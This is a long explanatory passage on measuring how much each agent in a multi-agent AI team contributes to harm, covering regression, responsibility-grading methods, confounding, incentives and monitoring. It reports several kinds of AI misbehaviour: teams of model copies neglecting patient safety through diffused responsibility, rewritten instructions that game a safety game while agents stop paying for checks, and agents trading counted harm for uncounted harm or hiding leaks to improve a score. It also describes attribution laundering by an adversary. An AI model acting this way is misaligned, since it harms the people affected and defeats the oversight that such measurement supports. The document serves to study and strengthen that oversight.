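Episodes with A have an average harm rate of 5 and episodes without A have a rate of 0, so A's coefficient is +5. B's coefficient is also +5. An operator who trusted these coefficients would expect replacing A to halve the pair's harm rate, but it would actually reduce the rate to zero. The operator might also withdraw A from teams without B, where A does no harm.

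The usual remedy is an *interaction term*, an extra column that equals 1 only when both agents take part:

*y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + ε*

Here the regression gives 0 for each agent and +10 per 100 for the pair. The estimate of the pair's coefficient comes from all four harm rates:

*interaction = rate with both − rate with A only − rate with B only + rate with neither*

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of a single agent's effect estimated from the same records, because all four rates add noise. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many episodes as detecting a single agent's effect of the same size. The operator also needs episodes in which A and B worked apart. If they have always worked together, the columns for A, for B and for the pair are identical, and ridge regression would split the ten leaks equally among the three.

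An interaction does not prove that two agents do something together that neither does alone. In the earlier coder-and-reviewer example, the interaction between the better coder and the better reviewer is 2 − 4 − 3 + 6 = +1, only because a better coder leaves fewer leaks for the better reviewer to catch. Logistic regression needs almost no interaction term for that team. It can also match the rates in the table above without an interaction term, by making both agents' odds ratios very large. But converting its predictions into an average contribution over each agent's episodes would again give +5 for A and +5 for B, which doesn't show that the harm needs both agents, even though the model predicts well.

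### The cost of testing every pair

Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. If each episode uses five agents chosen at random, a given pair works together in about one episode in 120. After 10,000 episodes, the average pair has shared about 80. By the earlier estimate, detecting a rise in the harm rate from 1% to 2% takes 2,300 episodes with the agent. Collecting that many for every pair would take about 280,000 episodes, and more would be needed because estimates of interactions are noisier. Testing all the pairs at the 5% level would also produce about 61 false alarms.

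The operator can shorten the list by asking how the harm could happen. A leak like the one above needs an agent that can read private data and another that can publish. If five agents have the first permission and four others have the second, only 20 pairs need testing. The operator should make this list before looking at the outcomes, because a search through old incidents will turn up some pair that appears in many of them by chance.

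### How sports models rate combinations

Basketball analysts have the same problem with pairs of players. In *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus*, Josephs and Upton (2024) first try adding a column to the regression for every pair. In their invented game between teams of three, player A never plays without player B, and ordinary ridge regression rates A at 1.64 and B at 0.35. With the pair columns added, both ratings are about 0.25, and A and B rank as the best pair. But the regression now has 15 columns and only five lineups, so the division of credit depends heavily on the ridge penalty. Josephs and Upton consider the method unworkable for groups larger than two.

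The alternative method starts from a *hypergraph*, a network in which one link can join more than two members. Here, each link is a lineup and its members are the players. The method keeps one column per player but adds rows for smaller groups. For example, one row might hold the combined score from all the time A and B spent on the court together.

This makes it possible to rank pairs and trios, but a group's rating is still the sum of its players' ratings. For the Philadelphia 76ers in 2021–22, Joel Embiid was rated 14.1, James Harden 8.9, and the pair 22.9, which differs from their sum only by rounding. Josephs and Upton interpret some highly rated pairs as possible synergies. But the method cannot rate a pair above or below the sum of its members' ratings, so it could not detect that A and B leak data only together.

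A second version gives every player, pair and larger group its own value. To stop the estimates from jumping around, it penalises differences between groups that share members:

*penalty = λ × Σ w × (difference between the two groups' values)²*

The weight *w* between two groups is the number of members they share divided by the number of different members they have in total. Lineups ABD and ABE share two of four players, so their weight is ½. Under this version, Tyrese Maxey had a higher individual value than Harden (94.2 against 73.9), but Embiid and Harden ranked first among pairs, and Embiid and Maxey ranked tenth.

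This is closer to what an operator needs, and neither version includes an opposing team, which helps. But the smoothing can make a dangerous pair look safer. Agent A's own row would cover all its episodes and have a harm rate of 5, as would B's, so the penalty would pull the pair's estimate from 10 towards 5. Josephs and Upton judged their ratings mainly by comparing them with other basketball statistics and with what fans know about the players. An operator could instead check whether the values predict harm in later episodes.

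Grassetti, Lambardi di San Miniato and Mameli (2026), in *Revisiting player contributions in regularized adjusted plus-minus models*, add one interaction effect for each complete lineup:

*lineup's performance = sum of its players' effects + the lineup's own effect*

The model restricts every player's effect to zero or higher, which makes the results easier to draw as stacked bars. A lineup's own effect can be positive or negative. The model assumes lineup effects are centred on zero and estimates how widely they vary. A wide spread means that the combination of players matters a lot.

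In the NBA, this spread fell from about 4.1 in 2002–03 to about 1.0 in 2022–23. The spread for individual players changed little and was about 4.6 in 2022–23. Grassetti and colleagues conclude that a modern NBA lineup is little more than the sum of its players. They found more teamwork in the Euroleague, Europe's top competition, where the spread was about 6.2 in 2018–19, compared with 1.2 in the NBA that season. The best lineup of the Euroleague champions, CSKA Moscow, had a lower sum of individual effects than the next four lineups but made up for it with a large lineup effect.

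These comparisons are uncertain because most lineups play together too little for a precise estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 12 for the Euroleague and from about 0.1 to 4.2 for the NBA in the same season, so the two overlap.

The model still suggests a useful first step for AI teams. Before searching for particular pairs, an operator can estimate how much lineups vary beyond the sum of their agents' effects, which takes far less data than estimating 1,225 separate interactions. The operator should drop the rule that individual effects cannot be negative, because under that rule the model cannot represent a reviewer that reduces harm. The model also estimates a separate effect for each exact lineup. If A and B leak data in 30 different lineups, it will show 30 raised effects, and the operator has to notice which two agents those lineups share.

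### Teams that are less safe than one agent

Combinations can also cause harm when every agent runs on the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. The manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder. The coders could not message one another.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis was fatal. The agents had 400 artificial patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of the cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program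 could meet both goals, because catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. A team using Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A safety test of a single agent does not predict how a team of its copies will behave, and neither does a test of the team on a different task.

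Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a psychology term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could act. A coder told to build one part may never run the whole program. If it does, and sees patients being sent home to die, it may treat the problem as someone else's job. This failure is hard to train away because agents are often right to stay within their assigned task.

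The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and note, for each run, whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had seen harmful results, and whether any had then tried to fix them. It also looked for agents that passed the problem to someone else or argued that it did not need fixing. It had to support each finding with a quotation from the transcript. With Mythos Preview, teams tested less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix what they noticed. This is striking because any one of a team's nine agents could have done these things.

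The reader had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its findings even though the researchers told it to require evidence.

They then used regression to see how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing. The table pools 1,054 sepsis runs from five models:

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team (points) | Gain left after accounting for the three behaviours | Share explained |
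|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The gains are solid evidence of cause and effect because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random. The shares of those gains explained by the three behaviours are weaker evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, because they only observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. An agent that puts patients first for some other reason would both attempt more fixes and build a safer program. On the news task, the three behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that result was not statistically significant.

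### Why a safety lead and a document helped

The *safety lead* was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to change any file, including other coders' files. The *safety document* was a set of requirements for the whole program. The manager wrote it before dividing the work and shared it with every coder.

The lead and the document seem to have worked in different ways. Teams with a lead went back to testing the whole program and fixing what they found, much as a single agent would. The document barely changed how often teams did either, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the work. Together, the lead and the document brought teams up to the level of single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, teams came within a few points of single agents for every model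 except Opus 4.6, which still had an 8-point gap.

Several more obvious remedies failed. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole program. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either, perhaps because each coder could still leave a shared duty to the others. A group chat recovered 54 of the 59 points with Mythos Preview but none with Opus 4.6.

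The single agent is only a reference point and does not prove what the right balance between safety and cost is. A program that treated every patient would have a perfect safety score but cost $4,000 per patient. The results also cover only Claude models.

Part of a team's harm can come from its structure. Suppose one agent working alone leaks data in 4 of every 100 features, and a team of nine copies leaks data in 10. Replacing one copy with another changes nothing, so each agent's contribution, measured against an identical replacement, is zero. The extra six leaks come from the way the operator divided the work, and no ranking of the agents would reveal them. To measure them, the operator has to vary the structure as well as the agents, by randomly assigning whole team designs and giving each design its own indicator in the regression.

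The safety lead doesn't fit this distinction entirely, because it runs on the same model as the other coders but its different instructions make it a different agent. If appointing one lowers the harm rate from 10 to 4, the lead's contribution is −6 compared with an ordinary coder. An operator who looked only at models would miss this effect and might pay for a more capable model when changing one coder's role would have been enough.

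Some features of a team's structure are easy to test. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that performance fell significantly more in teams whose models came from one family than in mixed teams. The first agent in the sequence also had disproportionate influence, and reversing the order recovered up to 24 percentage points of accuracy. An operator can add one column for single-family teams and another for which agent goes first, instead of 1,225 columns for pairs.

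### Grading responsibility in a single episode

After one harmful episode, an investigator may want to know how responsibility falls on several agents at once. *AUDITA* looks for the smallest set of messages whose removal would have averted the harm. It sometimes has to hold other messages fixed at what they actually were while testing that set. The grade is:

*responsibility = 1 / (messages in the set + messages held fixed)*

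An agent that appears in several such sets gets the highest of its grades. If A and B were both needed for a leak, removing either one's message would have prevented it, so each has responsibility 1. If either would have been enough, both messages have to be removed to prevent the leak, so each has responsibility ½. The grades therefore do not have to add up to 1. The method can also grade an omission, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt, and it gives zero to a command that never took effect.

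Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a measure for the whole team. They rerun the episode with each agent removed in turn, and then with all of them removed, and record how far the probability of harm falls each time. The *synergy residual* compares the results:

*residual = (effect of removing all agents − sum of the effects of removing each one) / effect of removing all agents*

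A value near 1 means that removing just one agent, whichever it was, would not have prevented the harm. The table applies both measures to simple cases in which removing all the agents always prevents the harm.

| What the harm required | Agents whose removal alone averts it | Synergy residual | Responsibility in *AUDITA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | A | 0 | A 1, B 0 |
| Both A and B | A, B | −1 | 1 each |
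| Either A or B | none | +1 | ½ each |
| C, and either A or B | C | 0 | C 1, A and B ½ each |

Despite its name, the residual is negative for the leak at the start of this section, which needed both agents, and positive when agents can stand in for one another. Sardianos and colleagues designed it this way to expose what they call *attribution laundering*, in which an adversary spreads a harmful act across interchangeable agents so that each can show that removing it would have changed nothing. The more thoroughly the adversary does this, the closer the residual gets to 1.

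A residual of 0 is harder to interpret. In the last row, the overlap between A and B cancels out the need for C, so the team has the same residual as one with a single culprit. An investigator should therefore report the separate effects along with the residual. Sardianos and his co-authors say that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in such mixed cases, and that ordinary backups installed for reliability would look like laundering. *HANSARD* also describes a design that nobody has yet built.

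Removing an agent can hide its role if another agent steps in. Suppose A published the private records, but B would have done so if A had not. In a rerun without A, the leak still happens. *HANSARD* handles this by holding B to what it did in the real episode, which was nothing. Removing A then prevents the leak, which identifies A as a cause. The report also states how many other agents the investigator had to hold to their original actions.

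Sardianos and colleagues also limit what an investigator may conclude from each kind of evidence. An investigator may use a story pieced together from a log only to form hypotheses. A claim about causes requires a sealed, complete log and reruns, and naming the responsible person or company also requires independent records from another organisation.

*AUDITA* has been tested more, though only in simulation. In the tests, a team of six agents worked on school mathematics problems, with faults planted in some runs. Of 145 harmful incidents, 138 were caused by both a solver that made a mistake and an aggregator that failed in its duty to catch it. Ordinary failure attribution would have identified only the solver. However, that figure depends heavily on the aggregator's assigned duty. Changing only the rules about which agent had which duty changed the verdict on who was at fault in about 70%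 of cases.

The researchers measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones, with 0 meaning no error. *AUDITA* had an average error of 0.16 or 0.17, depending on the version, compared with 0.22 for Shapley values and 0.59 for a language model that read the transcripts. The correct grades came from the same theory of responsibility that *AUDITA* uses, which favours it over methods that define responsibility differently. Shapley values still did better than *AUDITA* with the smallest model.

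A more convincing test used 300 simulated robot accidents that were nobody's fault. *AUDITA* blamed no one, while language models that read the records named a culprit every time, even though the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. In another test, two accidents differed only in whether a second command had physically taken effect. Their records were identical, so no reader of the records could tell them apart.

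The method works only if the investigator can rerun the system exactly, and it uses only recorded messages. When the researchers moved 31% of the robots' coordination to unrecorded channels, the method missed some of the responsibility but did not shift it to innocent agents. Computing time doubles with each additional candidate, so the method can give an exact answer within one second for only about eight candidates.

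### Is a fair division always possible?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that some teams of people and AI agents make a fair division of responsibility mathematically impossible. They set four conditions:

- Only those whose actions affected the outcome can be responsible for it.
- Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome, given what they did and knew.
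- At least one person or agent must have more than a trivial share.
- The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops in which people and AI agents respond to one another. It gives each AI agent an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the agent acts without human approval and forms beliefs independently of its supervisor. If the lowest score in the loop is Λ, the proof says that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop of *n* members, the shares can then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). A full division is impossible when this total is below 1, which happens when:

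*Λ > 1 − 1/n*

For a loop of three agents, the threshold is about 0.67. In one of the paper's invented examples, a group of trading agents has a score of 0.62, so their shares can add up to as much as 1.14, which is enough to divide all of the responsibility among them. If the score rises to 0.70, the limit falls to 0.90 and a tenth of the responsibility is not assigned to any agent.

The result depends on its assumptions, and the second condition is the most doubtful. Suppose one person, working without any AI, does something that has a 10% chance of leaking data, and the data leaks. The second condition limits that person's share to 10%, but the fourth requires the shares to add up to 100%. The conditions therefore conflict for almost any unlikely harm, even without autonomous agents or feedback loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a fair division always exists below their threshold, but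 they assume that the limits on the shares add up to at least 100%.

The proof has a different problem when harm is common. One step limits how well people can foresee an outcome to the outcome's overall frequency plus a term that depends on how much they know about the agents, but the final limit leaves out the frequency. If data leaks in 90% of episodes, anyone can foresee a leak with 90% probability, however autonomous the agents are, yet the theorem would put that probability at zero for fully autonomous agents.

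The proof also assumes that nobody outside the loop can affect the outcome. This rules out any responsibility for a company that chose the agents or wrote their instructions, although a court would often consider such a company first. The paper's 3,000 computer-generated examples apply the same formulas, so they do not test any of these assumptions. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe the examples as a check of internal consistency.

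They also acknowledge that assigning responsibility to groups could remove the impossibility. Courts already do something similar when they hold each of several defendants liable for all of a shared harm.

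## Checking an estimate before acting on it

A regression on episode records assumes that an agent and its replacement had equally risky tasks, apart from any recorded differences. Operators seldom assign tasks that evenly. Suppose coder F is more careful than its replacement, R, so the operator gives F most of the payment features, which leak data far more often than display features do.

| | Payment features | Display features | All features |
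|---|---|---|---|
| F: harmful / episodes | 64 / 800 | 2 / 200 | 66 / 1,000 |
| F: harm rate per 100 | 8 | 1 | 6.6 |
| R: harmful / episodes | 24 / 200 | 16 / 800 | 40 / 1,000 |
| R: harm rate per 100 | 12 | 2 | 4.0 |
| F compared with R | −4 | −1 | +2.6 |

F is safer on both types of feature but looks more harmful overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Adding an indicator for the type of feature changes F's estimated contribution from +2.6 to −2.5 per 100, with a standard error of 1.3. More data would not correct the raw estimate, because ten times as many episodes would only narrow its 95% interval to between 2.0 and 3.2, where every value has the wrong sign.

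The same thing happens in the logs of routers, which choose a model for each query. If a router sends harder queries to a larger model, a simple comparison may make the larger model look worse (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*).

The regression can correct only for risks that somebody recorded. An operator can use sensitivity analysis, which Frauen and colleagues suggest for logs of this kind, to calculate how large an unrecorded difference would have to be to overturn the result. For F's advantage to disappear, R's payment features would have to be 1.5 times as risky as F's, and its display features twice as risky. The engineers who assigned the features can probably say whether that is plausible.

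Random assignment removes the bias, and the random sample can be fairly small. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) proves that a randomised experiment, combined with replays of each model on saved inputs, is enough to compare models. Adding a large biased log can make the comparison more precise, but the comparison is valid without it. The proof covers single responses, not long interactions, so a team of agents usually needs random rotation of its members instead.

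### Controls that hide an agent's own effect

Adding more controls can also make an estimate worse. Suppose F writes a password into the code of 4 in every 100 features and R does so in 12. Data leaks from half of the features that contain a password, whoever wrote them, and from no others. The harm rates are 2 and 6 per 100, so F's contribution is −4 per 100. If the operator controls for whether the code contained a password, the regression compares F's features with passwords to R's features with passwords, which leak equally often. F's estimated contribution becomes zero because the control removes the effect of F writing passwords into code less often.

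*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) sorts control variables by their place in the causal chain. The regression should include common causes of the assignment and the harm, such as the type of feature. It should exclude steps between the agent's work and the harm, such as the password, and later effects of those steps, such as a reviewer's comments about the password. It should also exclude effects of the harm itself, such as an emergency patch. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for anything that happens after the treatment "almost always a bad idea".

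Recording a control before the episode is a good rule, but a control that follows it can still bias the estimate. Cinelli and colleagues describe a variable that shares one hidden cause with the assignment and another with the outcome. Controlling for that variable creates a bias where there was none.

Teammates can be bad controls too. If an orchestrator decides when to call a security reviewer, part of its effect on harm comes from that decision. A regression that controls for whether the reviewer was called leaves that part out of the orchestrator's contribution. To measure the orchestrator's full effect, the operator should control only for teammates the operator assigned, not those the orchestrator called.

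### When an agent or its teammates change

When an agent gets a new model version or a rewritten prompt, its earlier record may be of little use in judging it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gives an extreme example from a two-agent game. Each agent has to choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, and it has to pay to check.

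An automatic tool rewrote Muse Spark 1.1's instructions to raise the model's score in this game. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of opportunities in which agents paid for a check fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on the option that looked most valuable always being the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when the least valuable option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. With its original instructions, the model succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of those games, respectively. An operator who looked only at the team's score would have approved the new instructions, even though agents had almost stopped paying for safety checks.

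Starting again from nothing after every update wastes data, though. The operator can use the old estimate as a starting guess and widen its standard error to allow for the change:

*standard error of the starting guess = √(old standard error² + typical change²)*

The typical change is how much earlier updates altered contributions, after allowing for noise in the estimates. If it is 2 per 100, F's old estimate of −2.5 is still the starting guess for the new version, but its standard error rises from 1.3 to √(1.3² + 2²) = 2.4. If the first tests of the new version then give +1.0, with a standard error of 1.5, weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a combined estimate of about 0, with a standard error of 1.3.

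After this step, the 2,000 episodes that compared the old version of F with R count only as much as about 600 new ones. Even an unlimited number of old episodes would count only as much as about 870, because they cannot show what the update changed. The method also assumes that this update resembles earlier ones. If an update gives the agent new tools, or if someone tuned the update on the harm score, the evaluator needs to assume a larger typical change or discard the old episodes.

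An agent's contribution can change even when the agent does not. The reviewer in the original example prevents 9 harmful episodes per 100 by catching 60% of the coder's leaks. If a new version of the coder leaks data in only 5 of every 100 features, the same reviewer prevents 3. The reviewer's catch rate is likely to change less than its contribution, although the new coder's leaks may be harder to spot.

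The old episodes can still help estimate the contributions of teammates that haven't changed, provided that the old and new versions of the changed agent have separate indicators. To measure the effect of the change, the operator can run both versions for a while, choosing between them at random for each episode.

### When pay, routing or training depends on the score

Publishing a score can change the behaviour it measures. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said they had responded by accepting only healthier candidates. The adjustment did not prevent this, because surgeons know things about their patients that the database doesn't record. Even with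 a fair adjustment, a surgeon who has few patients can score badly by chance, and the sickest patients add the most to that risk.

Dranove and colleagues compared older heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. The report cards helped match patients to hospitals, but they also shifted surgery towards healthier patients. Overall, costs rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for sicker patients. A study of surgical patients alone could have missed this because it would have left out the patients surgeons turned away. If agents can decline tasks, the operator should likewise track every task it offers them, including those they refuse.

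An agent or its owner can also improve the agent's score by choosing its partners. In the earlier coder-and-reviewer example, the coder adds 2 harmful episodes per 100 compared with its replacement if both work with the weaker reviewer, but only 1 if both work with the better reviewer. Controlling for the reviewer does not help if the coder works only with the better one, because there are then no records of it working with the weaker one.

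An agent can also improve its harm score by replacing harm that is counted with harm that isn't. If the score covers leaks but not outages, training on it may produce a coder that prevents leaks by shutting down services. If the operator counts only leaks found within 30 days, making leaks harder to find improves the score, just as preventing them does. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives the example of the bank Wells Fargo, where strong bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

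In open markets, an agent's owner can discard a bad record. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep working honestly or cheat once, abandon its reputation and start again under a new identity. Reputation deters cheating less when a new identity costs less and can attract work faster. A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats strengthens the deterrent but also makes honest work more expensive. The paper treats an agent's rating and the amount of evidence behind it as separate quantities. An operator should report both, so that a spotless record of 20 episodes is not mistaken for one of 2,000.

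A score from one type of task may not apply to another. *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes keeping separate records for different kinds of task and noting how thoroughly each result was verified.

### Why a shared score can discourage safety checks

Scoring only the team avoids some of these problems but creates another, because an agent can gain by skipping worthwhile work. Suppose each of two agents can run a check that costs it 6 and adds 10 to the team's earnings. Both checks are worth running, but if the agents split all the earnings equally, each receives only 5 from its own check and does better by skipping it.

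Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) showed that this difficulty is not limited to equal shares. If one agent skips its check, earnings fall by 10, but nobody can tell which agent was responsible. To deter both agents, the payment rule would have to cut each one's pay by at least 6, or 12 in total, which is more than the 10 that is missing. Lecture notes by Border (2004), also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, set out the general proof that when agents can adjust their effort gradually and the team always shares out exactly what it earns, no rule based on output alone makes the most efficient effort stable.

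The operator can avoid this problem by not paying out everything the team earns. With both checks, the team earns 20. The operator could pay each agent 7 if earnings reach 20 and nothing if they fall short, keeping the other 6. Each agent then gains 1 by running its check. But if harm depends partly on luck, a team that did everything right will sometimes be paid nothing. Rasmusen (1987) also argued that the theorem need not hold for agents that dislike risk.

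Some language models respond to such incentives almost exactly as the theory predicts. In another version of the two-agent game, Malenfant told a model what share of the team's reward it would receive. Checking benefited the model only if that share exceeded 0.35 plus the cost of the check. GPT-5.6 Sol switched to checking within 0.013 of this threshold on average. It never checked just below the threshold and always checked just above it, although checking was better for the team in both cases. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the threshold.

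Fable 5, by contrast, paid for 97.9% of the checks that went against its own interest. That does not make it reliably cooperative, because in the full game, where its partner was no longer scripted, it paid for a check in only 26.7% of cases. These models had read their payoffs in the prompt, so the results do not show that agents react to a score they have not been told about or trained on.

### When monitoring individual agents is worth the cost

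Holmström's informativeness principle holds that an additional measurement is valuable only if it provides information about what the agent did that the existing measurements do not. In his example, an insured person can take precautions against a burglary but cannot influence how much the burglar takes, so the burglary is evidence about the precautions but the size of the loss adds nothing. Likewise, if a coder has left a database open, the number of customers who happened to be in it may provide no further information about the coder's care.

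The measurement also has to pay for itself. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models an operator that can either rely on a fixed monitor or pay a supervising agent to reduce the noise in the measure of the team's work. For a team of a given size, the supervisor is certain to be worthwhile if:

*qσ√(rnG) / (1 + rcGσ²) ≥ 4√k*

*q* is the value of a unit of output, *σ* is the noise in the measure, *n* is the number of agents and *G* is how much that number increases the noise. *c* is the agents' cost of effort, *r* is their aversion to variable rewards and *k* is the cost of supervision. The condition is easiest to meet when output is valuable, supervision is cheap and the agents are efficient.

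The supervisor is worth using only when the noise is moderate, because the fixed monitor is good enough when there is very little noise and the supervisor costs too much when there is a great deal. The model is purely theoretical and assumes identical agents that respond to rewards. Its supervisor also measures the team's total work, so the conditions apply to scoring individuals only by analogy.

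An operator can calculate more directly whether a comparison is worth running. Suppose a coder handles 20,000 features a year, and there is a one in ten chance that it doubles the harm rate from 1% to 2%. Comparing it with its replacement on 2,300 episodes each would detect this with 80% probability, and replacing it would avoid 200 harmful episodes a year. On average, the comparison would therefore prevent 0.1 × 0.8 × 200 = 16 harmful episodes a year, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than those episodes would. For a coder that handles 1,000 features a year, it would prevent less than one.

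Individual scores can also create bad incentives. Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation or encourage collusion. For example, a reviewer that competes with a coder for work has less reason to help the coder fix a leak. Corts (2007) argues that holding a team jointly accountable can be better even when individual measures exist, because it discourages workers from neglecting tasks that their own measures leave out.

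A middle option is to measure small groups of agents. Halac, Kremer and Winter (2024) find in *Monitoring Teams* that the best groups in their model are equal in size, and that each includes some agents with high costs of effort and some with low costs.

### Testing the method on known answers

Before trusting an estimate, the operator can plant an agent with a known fault. In the original example, the reviewer lets through 6 of the coder's 15 leaks per 100 features. A copy of the reviewer that approves a random third of features without reading them would let through 9, made up of 5 in the features it doesn't read and 4 in the rest, so its true contribution compared with the normal reviewer is +3. With 1,000 episodes for each reviewer, the estimate should be close to +3, with a standard error of about 1.2. If it is near zero, or if the coder's estimate rises instead, something is wrong with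 the records or the model.

The faulty reviewer should run in a test environment, where its leaks cannot reach customers. To find out whether biased assignment distorts the results, the operator should let the usual process choose the faulty reviewer's tasks, without telling the engineers which reviewer it is. The operator can also enter one agent under two names. The two estimates should be about equal, and a large difference suggests that the two names received different tasks.

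Another test is to predict harm rates for lineups left out of the regression. Random held-out episodes are too easy a test, because they mostly come from lineups already in the data. In the four-lineup example, the linear form predicted 6 harmful episodes per 100 for A+C, and the logistic form about 4. But the linear prediction alone has a standard error of about 2.5, so even after 1,000 episodes of A+C, any harm rate between about 1 and 11 per 100 would be compatible with it. A regression fitted to few records can pass this test simply because its predictions are imprecise.

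The operator should also repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices. For example, three penalties, two replacement agents and two sets of controls make 12 estimates. If 11 of them favour replacing the agent, the conclusion does not depend much on these choices. If the sign of the estimate depends on which replacement agent is used, the operator first has to decide which one it would really use. The operator should list the 12 versions before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the most convenient one.

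To see what estimates noise alone would produce, the operator shuffles the harm scores among episodes of the same task type and period. This breaks any link between agents and harm but keeps the lineups as they were. Swapping two agents' names throughout the records wouldn't work, because it would only swap their estimates. After each shuffle, the operator refits the regression and records the worst agent's estimate, repeating the process about 1,000 times.

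Suppose there are 50 agents and each estimate has a standard error of 1.4. If the estimates were independent, the highest estimate among 50 harmless agents would typically be about +3.1, and it would exceed +4.3 in one shuffle in 20. A highest estimate of +3.5 in the real data is therefore unremarkable. However, shuffling does not account for unrecorded differences in risk, so an agent that always receives the most dangerous payment features will stand out from the shuffled results even if it is perfectly careful.

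### How much evidence each decision needs

An estimate that justifies reading an agent's transcripts may be far too weak to support a lawsuit. The decisions also depend on different questions:

| Decision | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate further | Could this agent be causing harm? | A rough estimate or a few suspicious episodes |
| Reroute tasks | On which tasks would another agent do better? | Separate estimates for each type of task |
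| Withdraw the agent | Would its replacement cause less harm on the same work? | A comparison with that replacement, confirmed on new episodes |
| Assign legal liability | Did it cause this particular harm, and who answers for it? | Complete logs, reruns and proof of who controlled the agent |

Rerouting work based on an agent's overall score can increase harm. If an operator took F off payment features because of its raw figure of +2.6, and swapped its workload with R's, the expected number of harmful episodes per 2,000 would rise from 106 to 124. F should keep the payment features because its advantage over R is four times as large there.

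Withdrawing an agent does not always require a statistically significant result. Suppose an agent's estimated contribution is +1.5 harmful episodes per 100, with a standard error of 1.0, and it will run 2,000 more episodes. Replacing it would avoid an expected 30 harmful episodes. If the switch is as undesirable as 10 harmful episodes, the operator should make it, even though the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to +3.5. This reasoning fails if the operator picked the agent because it had the worst estimate among 50 agents. The operator should first test such an agent on new episodes, and can suspend it during the test if the possible harm is severe.

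Liability concerns a single event, so an agent's average contribution cannot settle it. Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. As with the two reviewers, harm rates give only a range for the probability that the choice of agent caused a given harmful episode. The lower end of that range is (*p₂* − *p₁*) / *p₂*, where *p₂* is the harm rate with the agent and *p₁* the rate with its replacement. The rates alone would meet the court's threshold only if they were free of bias and the rate with the agent was more than double the rate with its replacement. They still would not show whether the agent's supplier, its operator or whoever wrote its instructions was at fault.

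### What a reported estimate must state

Readers need enough detail to tell what the figure compares, how far to trust it and when it stops applying. A report on coder F could read:

> Coder F, with its March model and instructions, caused an estimated 2.5 fewer leaks per 100 features than coder R (95% interval from 5.1 fewer to 0.1 more). This figure weights payment and display features equally and comes from 2,000 features, of which 106 leaked data within 30 days of release. It does not count outages or other harm. Engineers chose the coder for each feature, and the analysis controls for the type of feature but not for other risks. It uses no penalty. F's advantage would disappear if R's payment features were 1.5 times as risky as F's and its display features twice as risky. In a separate test, the same method estimated a planted fault of +3 at +2.4. The estimate supports keeping F on payment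 features, but it does not establish the cause of any single leak. It no longer applies once F, R or the reviewer changes.
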